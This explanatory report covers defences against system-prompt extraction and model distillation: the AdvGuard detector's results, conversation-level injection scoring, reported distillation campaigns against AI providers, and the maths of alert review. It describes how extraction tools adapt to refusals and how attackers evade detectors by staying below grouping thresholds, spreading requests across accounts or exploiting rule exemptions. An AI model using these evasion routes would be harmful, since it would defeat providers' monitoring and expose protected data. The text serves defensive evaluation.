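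When the innocent traffic consisted of conversations, AdvGuard had 100% recall and a false positive rate between 1.3% and 3.4%. The other two tools detected 85% to 90% of attacks. The team then trained the graph network on three of the four attack families and tested it on the fourth, holding out each family in turn. Recall averaged 99.98% across the four tests, with no false alarms. But these tests used ready-made groups, half of them attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well the other stages work.

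The F1 scores in the main results, which combine precision and recall, don't fit the stated mix of queries. For one combination, the paper reports a recall of 99.95%, a false positive rate of 3.4% and an F1 of 98%. With one attack for every nine innocent queries, those rates imply a precision of about 77% and an F1 of 87%. A separate test in the paper, which combined all four attack families with WildChat, has consistent figures, with a reported F1 of 86% and a precision that works out at 76%.

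About a quarter of the queries AdvGuard marked in that test were therefore innocent, even though attacks made up a tenth of the traffic. If only one query in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision below 3%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 for this reason and reports recall with the false positive rate held below 10%.

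### Inside the attack loop

The team also placed AdvGuard between the attacker and the model. Whenever AdvGuard blocked a query, PLeak or LeakAgent received a refusal and could adjust its next attempt. The targets were the open models GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

AdvGuard cut the share of system prompts that the attacks recovered exactly from 73–95% to at most 1%. When cases where the recovered text contained the whole prompt plus other text are also counted, the share fell from 74–98% to 1–9%. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds to each query.

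Partial leakage was sometimes higher. When LeakAgent attacked Qwen 2.5, AdvGuard reduced a measure of word overlap with the real prompt only from 0.94 to 0.52. PromptKeeper, the statistical check on replies, reduced it to 0.34 and prevented exact recovery about as well as AdvGuard. AdvGuard's practical advantage is that it needs neither the replies nor their token probabilities.

These results cover the whole pipeline, so they don't show how often the graph stages did the blocking. In a separate test, the single-message classifier alone detected 69% of attack queries, and adding the groups raised that to 100%. In another test, with attacks from different sources, the classifier alone detected at least 95%. The graph seems to help most when individual queries look harmless.

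### Thirty queries or ten

AdvGuard's graph stages don't act on a group until it contains 30 queries. The paper also sets a "time-to-detect" of 10 queries, but defines the term in two ways. The main text defines it as the number of queries AdvGuard observes before the graph network triggers a block, which can't be 10 if the network needs at least 30. An appendix defines it as the number of queries between consecutive graph checks once a group has reached the minimum.

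Only the appendix's definition fits the rest of the design. Under that definition, the graph-based check can block an attacker no earlier than the thirtieth related query. Until then, the attacker only has to get past the single-message classifier. A group that escapes the first check is checked again ten queries later.

The team tested smaller minimums. In the example they report in detail, the results were:

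| Minimum group size | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 71.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 98.0% | 0% |

A minimum of 20 queries would have lowered recall by one percentage point and allowed a check ten queries sooner, which looks like a better choice for most operators. Even 20 queries is more than the longest sequence described in *Just Ask*, and most of the successful extractions in the Nevan audit took a single message. The graph would never come into use against attacks that short. It is better suited to automated tools that send many variants within a single session.

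### Conditions the tests didn't cover

The innocent conversations averaged between 4 and 12 turns, depending on the collection, so few of them could have produced 30 related queries. The team also shuffled thousands of queries from many people into each test stream, which doesn't resemble one person's session. A programmer who spends an afternoon refining the same function might well send 30 similar queries, and the network's input contains no words to show that they concern code. A false alarm would lock the programmer out for the rest of the session. An operator should measure how often AdvGuard wrongly flags its heaviest users before allowing it to block anyone.

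The attacks may have been unusually easy to group because they came from published tools and prompt sets, which can contain many variants of one request. The team acknowledges that AdvGuard may be less sensitive to queries that differ widely in style. All the prompts were in English, so the tests don't show whether AdvGuard would link a question in French to its English equivalent.

The choice of target models affects the leakage figures more than detection, because AdvGuard examines only the queries. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the other three are small by current standards, so their leak rates, with or without AdvGuard, are not a reliable guide to those of a current commercial model.

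AdvGuard also keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups and clears the graph periodically, for example every 24 hours. If a slow attacker sends fewer than 30 related queries between resets, only the single-message check applies. Queries from cooperating accounts never enter the same graph, and the design does not cover instructions that arrive through retrieved documents or tools.

PLeak and LeakAgent adapted to refusals, but neither tried to keep its queries from being grouped together. The team argues that rewording every query or spreading queries over several identities would make extraction slower and more expensive, which is plausible but untested. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which deals with attacks on classifiers, warns that detectors based only on similarity often need a high threshold to limit false alarms, which can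 let attackers who adapt evade them.

### Other ways to score a conversation

Some services need a check that runs without any language model. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes one for prompt injection spread over several turns. Phrase patterns give each message a score between 0 and 1. Averaging those scores doesn't work, because forty messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as one. Corll's formula instead adds to the highest score:

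score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that match a pattern + 0.15 × (number of pattern types − 1)

The software blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 for the same type of pattern give the conversation a score of 0.95 (0.5 + 0.45). One message scoring 0.3 among four gives about 0.41, so the conversation passes. The software also raises the total when scores rise from turn to turn or when messages nearly repeat. Near-repeats add 0.7, so a user who sends the same long message four times in a row with small edits gets blocked even if nothing in it is suspicious.

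Corll measured a recall of 90.8%, a false positive rate of 1.2% and a precision of 81.5% on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 benign ones. Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in an existing collection of jailbreak prompts. Recall was zero on two other collections, whose attacks used innocuous language. The bookshop customer's four requests would also score zero.

Mishra and colleagues combine three signals that don't depend on particular phrases: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. They trained a small network on these signals and tested it on 972 conversations, with attacks written by people. The network ranked a random attack above a random innocent conversation 91.9% of the time. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, scored 69.5% on the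 same measure, but Qwen3Guard, a similar tool, scored 99.7%. An operator that can run Qwen3Guard on whole transcripts may not need a specialised detector, although the attacks in this test were meant to elicit harmful content, not hidden text.

Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in an existing test collection. Every attack in it had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly. In their own main tests, they matched the lengths so that a detector couldn't score well just by recognising long conversations.

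Even so, access to the conversation history seems to help. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector with and without earlier user messages. Including them cut its false positive rate from 51.2% to 22.0% and the share of attacks it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. A false positive rate of 22% is still far too high for blocking people automatically.

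Two other designs use more than the user's queries. *LeakSealer* (2025) groups past exchanges, including the chatbot's replies, into clusters. People label the malicious clusters, and a classifier is trained on those labels. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) addresses the gradual copying of a document collection with a defence that inserts markers when the application combines the system prompt, the user's query and the retrieved passages. The paper also considers attackers who know that a defence is present and change their queries to avoid it, which AdvGuard's tests did not.

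A monitor with high recall can still raise the alert too late. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on AI agents, including cases in which a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, typically about seven. The monitors they proposed ranked a harmful run above a benign one about 95% of the time. But when they counted only alerts that came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, every monitor did poorly on the split requests. Their tasks covered much more than extraction, but timing matters for extraction too, because a leaked secret can't be taken back. An operator choosing a conversation-level detector should therefore ask what share of attempts it flags before the protected information appears in a reply.

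## Finding campaigns run across thousands of accounts

AdvGuard links the queries within one session, so a distiller can avoid it by dividing the work among many accounts. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI received 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July 2026, from more than 4,000 users. That averages about four requests per user, well below the 30 related queries that AdvGuard's graph stages need before they act.

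Requests spread this thinly stand out only when someone compares the accounts. Only the provider can compare accounts across a whole service, so most public evidence about this kind of detection comes from what Anthropic and OpenAI have written about attacks on their own models.

### What links one account to another

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that looks harmless by itself. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, and many real analysts might write something similar. According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One way to find the shared template is to set aside the parts that change, such as the data to analyse,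 and compare what remains across accounts.

Payment details work in a similar way. A card that pays for one account reveals almost nothing, but a card that pays for 200 suggests that one customer controls them all. Shared IP addresses, which identify internet connections, can also link accounts. Distillers try to remove these links. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Any one of those accounts might look as if it belonged to an ordinary household, but thousands with the same unusual combination of traits may still attract attention.

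Timing can show that one program is directing many accounts. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek, traffic was synchronised across accounts in a way that suggested load balancing, which means spreading work so that no single account carries too much. In another campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A large group of accounts that switches together probably has one controller, although it is normal for a single customer to try a new model on its first day.

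Requests for reasoning are harder to interpret. A student may ask to see each step of a calculation, and a programmer may ask why a model chose one design over another. A distiller wants the reasoning for every kind of task because it makes good training data. Comparing accounts can reveal the same request for reasoning attached to thousands of unrelated questions. Anthropic has built detectors for requests that try to draw out reasoning, and tools that look for coordination among large numbers of accounts.

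None of these signals proves that a group is distilling a model. Suppose 300 students on a university course are given a worksheet with a prompt that asks the model to show its working. They all paste it in during the same class, over the campus network, on accounts that the university pays for. The students match on all four signals. To tell them from a distiller, a provider would have to consider how much they send, how long they continue and whether the university can vouch for them.

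Links between accounts can also connect people who have nothing to do with each other. Distillers often buy access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that treated everyone behind the network as one distiller would misclassify many of them. Linking accounts also means comparing payment and network data from innocent users, which intrudes on their privacy.

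Even a provider may see only part of a campaign. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillers spread their requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. Some requests pass through aggregators, which offer many companies' models and automatically obscure information about the user. Providers therefore have a reason to share what they find.

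### February: 16 million exchanges

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

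Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types and several routes into the service. Anthropic acknowledges that this variety made the coordination harder to detect. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the three campaigns lasted weeks to months. Anthropic does not say when each campaign started or how long it ran before Anthropic detected it.

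The company responded with classifiers to detect distillation traffic and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says distillers exploited most often. Banning accounts one at a time had limited effect because the proxy services replaced them.

Anthropic doesn't report how many legitimate accounts its methods flagged by mistake. It also doesn't estimate how much distillation it missed, so the total may be higher than the 16 million it found. The company couldn't say precisely how much the distillers gained. Klein called the improvements in their models "substantial" but gave no measurement.

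Anthropic had a political interest in the findings too. It already supported US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and it argued in the same post that distillation strengthened the case for them. That is a good reason for someone else to check its counts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes another campaign, which sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, and a memo to the US Congress in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. In April, ASIS International reported on a White House memo that alleged campaigns run through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

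### September: about 190 million exchanges

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 is much larger in scope. It gives exchange counts for campaigns by five Chinese companies, which add up to about 190 million:

| Company named | Exchanges | Period counted | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
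| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over 14 days, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 a day over three months. Some exchanges also yielded no new reasoning. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

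The rise from 16 million in February to 190 million in September is also not a reliable measure of growth in distillation, because Anthropic may have improved its detection or counted a wider range of activity.

A simple per-account usage limit would catch some campaigns and miss others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. During the ten days that Anthropic describes in detail, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six per account per day, which is fewer than many ordinary users send.

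Moonshot's requests were also unusually hard to recognise from their text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users. Because real customers wrote these questions, searching for repeated templates would be less useful than it was against bulk queries. The provider would have to rely more on account and network traits, such as the apparent location of most of Moonshot's accounts in Singapore and Japan.

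Some training data never passes through an account that the distiller controls. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company, probably to collect such conversations. The report gives no exchange counts for these two companies, so the total of 190 million excludes them. A provider can use monitoring to identify a reseller, but not to find out who later buys the reseller's records.

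When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group. It asks some users to verify their identity and bans the accounts of those who fail. It has also strengthened its classifiers, replaced Claude's full reasoning with summaries and restricted what new accounts can change in an existing conversation.

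The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it doesn't show how long each distillation campaign ran before Anthropic disrupted it. The periods in the table are only those over which Anthropic counted, so DeepSeek's 14 days, for example, do not mean that Anthropic stopped that campaign within two weeks. The distillation section also gives no error rate for linking accounts and no total number of accounts banned.

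### OpenAI's account of July

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the earliest activity the company observed to the first week of July. According to the Tribune, the requests began at a low volume on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July. The newspaper also reports that further investigation found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, and that OpenAI had fully disrupted that cluster by 28 July.

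The campaign therefore lasted almost four weeks, but OpenAI stopped it within about four days of the spike. It is less clear when OpenAI first noticed it. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company spotted low-level activity on 1 July. But OpenAI's phrase "earliest observed activity" could equally refer to requests that investigators found in old logs after the spike. If Johnson's reading is right, OpenAI watched a small campaign grow for three weeks; otherwise, its monitors missed the early stage.

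Reports also differ on the 15,000 users. Johnson says the number of suspicious users climbed to that level by 28 July, while The Tribune attributes it to OpenAI's investigation. If The Tribune is right, the case is a good example of working outward from known accounts. OpenAI started with more than 4,000 users who matched one pattern, then searched for related patterns and found a group almost four times as large. A wider search like this can also include more innocent people.

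OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts, strengthened its checks at sign-up and expanded its monitoring for related networks. It also closed a weakness that could have exposed another user's protected reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI introduced checks that can hold back a reply if it might expose reasoning. The company worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through their services, and shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

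OpenAI described the requests as attempts, "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not name the targeted models. The figure of 16,000 requests therefore measures only activity, and the amount of reasoning extracted could have been large or close to zero.

Security researchers reported related weaknesses to OpenAI, which confirmed them. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and their methods stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report. Their work independently supports the claim that outsiders could obtain protected reasoning, but it doesn't show who ran the campaign. A small number of suspicious requests can also be hard to interpret, because researchers testing a weakness in early July and distillers starting a campaign that week might have sent similar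 ones.

### October: the claimed fall of 90 to 99%

On 12 October, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence early. It based this claim on distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, as quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

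The range is wider than the percentages suggest, since distillers who had been taking a million tokens of reasoning would now be getting between 10,000 and 100,000. The measure also leaves out Claude's ordinary answers, which a competitor can still use as training data.

Anthropic made the measurement itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the measurement is not an independent audit, and that a fall in attacks on one platform doesn't show whether distillers have given up or gone to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the evidence for the safeguards comes from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will keep working.

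Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers took a million tokens a month before the change, and Anthropic detected them all. Afterwards it detects 50,000 a month but misses another 200,000, taken through accounts it hasn't linked. It would report a fall of 95%, when the true fall was 75%. The fall would also look larger if measured from the peak of Alibaba's campaign than from a quieter month, and The Straits Times doesn't say which dates were compared.

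The fall also can't show how well the monitoring works, because Anthropic changed several things at once. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three types of measure:

- limits on how reasoning data can move between accounts
- a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts
- bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers

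The limits on reasoning data can prevent a loss without the provider having to identify anybody. KultureGeek reports that, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting record of the model's reasoning. If restrictions like this produced most of the fall, providers may be able to protect reasoning while inspecting less of what users write.

Anthropic also says it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. That is much faster than the four weeks OpenAI's July campaign lasted, but it describes only Anthropic's quickest cases. According to The Tribune, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. That suggests it took enforcement seriously, though it isn't evidence of how large the fall was.

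### A false positive rate of what?

The Tribune reports that Anthropic claims a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for the two-stage classifier. That rate is the share of innocent items wrongly flagged, so the share of bans that fell on innocent people could be higher or lower. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times specifies whether an item is a single request, a conversation or something else.

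If an item is a request, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million innocent ones. If the same traffic also contained 1,000 extraction attempts and the classifier caught them all, half of the requests it blocked would still be innocent. Anthropic's headline figure doesn't show how common extraction is in the traffic the classifier checks, so outsiders can't work out the classifier's precision.

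The errors probably don't fall evenly on users. Someone writing recipes is unlikely to trigger the classifier, but the developer of a tutoring program that often asks for worked solutions may trigger it repeatedly. That developer's error rate could be well above 0.1% even if the overall figure is correct.

A mistaken block can also cost a customer money. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude replies. KultureGeek reports that the charge applies where Anthropic estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but Clubic points out that legitimate customers may pay for requests that produced no answer.

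OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published later, reports a different kind of measurement, an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If those rates held for a campaign of 16,000 attempts, as in July, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32.

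OpenAI's testers know about every attempt, so undetected attacks can't distort their figure. But the figure depends on how closely the automated attackers resemble real ones. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two measurements, and this test was also internal.

### Disputes over who was responsible

Shared payment details and timing are evidence that thousands of accounts are working together, but a provider can still be wrong about who controls them. Linking the accounts to a named company requires further evidence, particularly when several companies use the same proxy service.

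Anthropic's February report describes some evidence of this kind. The company traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata (information about a request other than its text). Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity on their platforms. This evidence is fairly strong if Anthropic's descriptions are accurate, but readers have to trust the company because it did not publish the metadata.

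OpenAI made a narrower claim with less support. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to provide more "for security reasons". This caution is sensible, since a distiller who knows which traits exposed its accounts can change them, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the claim. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many of the 15,000 users it connected with Moonshot, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole campaign to Moonshot.

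The accused companies have said little in response. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its article in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the October ones. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware, but that denial concerned one model and came before OpenAI's post, so it doesn't directly answer the later accusation. Also in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models.

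The Chinese government has been more direct. On 9 September, its Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds and argued that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate training method and says AI companies routinely distil their own models, but it objects to the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission. The ministry's argument about the technique therefore doesn't address Anthropic's main complaint, and its claim that the allegations lack factual grounds is difficult to assess without the underlying records.

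In their advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the allegations, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and dating the extraction back to at least late 2024. Anthropic's two threat reports name all of these except StepFun, and add Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is strong corroboration if the agencies relied on their own intelligence, but much weaker if they drew mainly on information from the AI companies.

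## From alert to human decision

Someone has to read the alerts before a provider can accuse anyone of running an extraction campaign. Extraction attempts are rare, so on a busy service most alerts are likely to be false, and there may be too many to read.

### What rarity does to an alert

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, 100 of which are extraction attempts, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert. A detector with 95% recall flags 95 of the attempts. The table compares two false positive rates: 3.4%, the highest in AdvGuard's tests on mixed traffic, and 0.1%, the upper limit Anthropic claims for its two-stage classifier.

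| False positive rate | Real attempts marked | Innocent messages marked | Precision | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 95 | About 34,000 | 0.3% | About 1,140 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% | About 36 hours |

At eight hours a day each, the first detector would occupy more than 140 reviewers and the second about five.

Let π be the share of messages that are attempts, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate. Then:

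precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

When attempts are this rare, precision is roughly π*R* / *F*. Perfect recall would raise the first detector's precision only from 0.28% to 0.29%, whereas cutting its false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision about thirtyfold.

On a test set where a tenth of the messages are attacks, the 3.4% detector would have a precision of about 76%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, calculates a similar decline for a real classifier, whose precision is 89% when one message in ten is an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. At one in 10,000, the rate in the example above, the same arithmetic gives about 0.7%.

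Published tests rarely come close to such conditions. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors of hijacked AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they trained ranked a random attack above a random innocent session 88% of the time, yet at an attack rate of 2% it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of its alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the innocent sessions resembled attacks. The same detector may therefore raise many more false alarms on a chatbot for programmers than on one for cooks, even if both face the same number of attackers.

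Too many false alarms also reduce the number of attempts that anyone acts on. Five reviewers can read about 1,200 alerts a day, which is enough to cover everything the 0.1% detector flags. With the 3.4% detector, they would get through only 3.5% of the queue. If they read in random order, they would find about three of the day's 100 attempts, even though the detector flags 95% of them.

Overloaded teams often change the detector's rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes sorting the alerts a rule produces from permanently narrowing the rule itself, which is what security practitioners describe doing. For example, an operator tired of alerts about programmers might exempt every message that contains code. An extractor could then avoid the check by adding a few lines of code, so such an exemption should at least have an expiry date.

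Checking fewer messages may be a better option. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that limiting checks to high-value decision points can raise the share of attacks among the cases examined. Suppose that 50,000 of the million messages belong to conversations where the model has a confidential document in its context, and that 80 of the 100 attempts are among them. If the operator runs the 3.4% detector only on those messages, precision rises from 0.3% to about 4%. The operator misses the 20 attempts made in other conversations, where there is less to steal.

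### Passing cases up in stages

In staged review, a check that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes those it flags to a slower model that uses more compute. A person then reviews the much smaller number of cases that remain.

One reason to do this is to limit computation. Pramod and colleagues show that when a monitor re-reads the whole conversation after each new message, the total text it processes grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 40 messages of equal length, it would process the equivalent of 820 messages. That is practical for a few suspicious conversations but probably not for every conversation.

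Suppose the second model keeps 90% of the real attempts it receives and 3% of the innocent messages:

| Stage | Real attempts left | Innocent messages left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the cheap check | 95 | About 34,000 | 0.3% |
| After the costlier model | About 86 | About 1,020 | 8% |

The reviewers now have about 37 hours of reading instead of 1,140, but the service misses nine or ten more extraction attempts because nobody reviews the cases that an earlier stage dismissed.

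The 3% figure is invented and may be hard to achieve. The only innocent messages that reach the second model are those the first flagged as possible attacks, so its error rate on ordinary traffic would be misleading. An operator should measure the second model's error rate on flagged messages.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Uber, which monitors more than 10,000 AI agent sessions a day on employees' computers. One model screens each session, and another investigates the suspicious ones by looking up source code, company policy and known attack methods. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, the two stages caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. Sending every task straight to the second stage caught about six more attacks, raising recall from 67% to 81%, but it also produced two false alarms and increased the cost per task by 29%. Li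 and colleagues chose to favour precision because a false alarm at Uber can trigger an expensive investigation.

The saving depends on how cheap the first stage is. Uber used a large language model even for screening, so a task settled at the first stage cost more than half as much as one that reached the second. An activation probe costs far less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a probe followed by a language-model classifier kept most of the classifier's performance at little more than the probe's cost. An operator may not need a specialised product for the second stage. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that capable general models with a very simple prompt consistently beat specialised commercial detectors across a wide range of misuse.

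Precision can be high by this stage. According to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's detector and judged 80% of them correct. But the figure excludes alerts that customers didn't grade, and the detector investigates existing security incidents, where attacks are much more common than in raw traffic. Precision was lowest, at 73%, for the first phase of an attack, when there is little context to examine.

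The last handover is from a model to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) bases the decision to hand over a case on the estimated chance that the model's verdict is wrong, the cost of an error and the cost of a review. If a review costs $1, a wrong verdict costs $50 and the reviewer would get the case right, a review is worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

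### Reading conversations at random

Staged review can't reveal an attempt that the cheap check missed. To find those, an operator can have people read a random sample of conversations, whether or not a detector marked them. If reviewers read a fraction *f* of all conversations, they skip any particular one with probability 1 − *f*. For an extractor with *n* conversations:

chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

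If they read one conversation in 1,000, the results are:

| Extractor's conversations | Chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore suited to detecting persistent extraction, but it is almost useless against somebody who gets a password in one attempt. The reviewer also has to recognise extraction when they read it. If they recognise half of the extraction conversations they see, the chance of finding someone who has 1,000 such conversations falls from 63% to 39%.

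Extraction is harder to recognize when the requests are divided among many accounts. A one-in-1,000 sample of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI reported in July would contain about 16, nearly all from different users. A reviewer would see them scattered among thousands of ordinary requests and might never connect them.

A random sample is also a weak measure of how many attempts a detector misses. If reviewers read 3,000 unmarked messages, which takes 100 hours, and find no attempts, they can be 95% confident that attempts make up less than about 0.1% of unmarked messages. In a service with a million messages a day, the detector could still have missed nearly 1,000 attempts while marking 95. Its recall could be 95% or as low as 9%. Planting test attempts and counting how many the detector marks measures recall more precisely, but only for the kinds of attack the operator thinks to plant.

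### Attack, curiosity, debugging or authorised test

"False positive" covers several situations that call for different responses. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, use four verdicts for alerts about computer networks, and the same verdicts work for a chatbot:

| Verdict | Example at the bookshop |
|---|---|
| True attack | A user gets the chatbot to reveal a database password |
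| Attack attempt | The user tries, but the chatbot refuses |
| Benign trigger | The shop's own tester extracts the system prompt as part of the job |
| False positive | A customer asks for the instructions for returning a book |

They applied these distinctions to 115 million alerts from four years at a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to true attacks, while at least 27% were failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule had matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. In interviews for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, security staff likewise attributed most of their apparent false positives to benign triggers. A better classifier can't remove all benign triggers, because the alert is often correct but lacks information about who the user is and why they are doing the activity.

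A reviewer should start with the reply. If it contains a working password, the operator needs to replace the password at once, whatever the user intended. The user's motive matters when deciding what happens to the account, and the reviewer can take longer over that decision.

Curious users tend to ask a plain question, such as "What were you told to do?", and give up or laugh it off when the chatbot refuses. An attacker is more likely to return with new wording, a new language or a request for the answer in code. Requests for the database password or another customer's order also suggest an attack, since someone who is curious about how chatbots work has little use for either. These signs are not conclusive, because a determined hobbyist can spend an afternoon on a system prompt and a careful attacker may ask only once.

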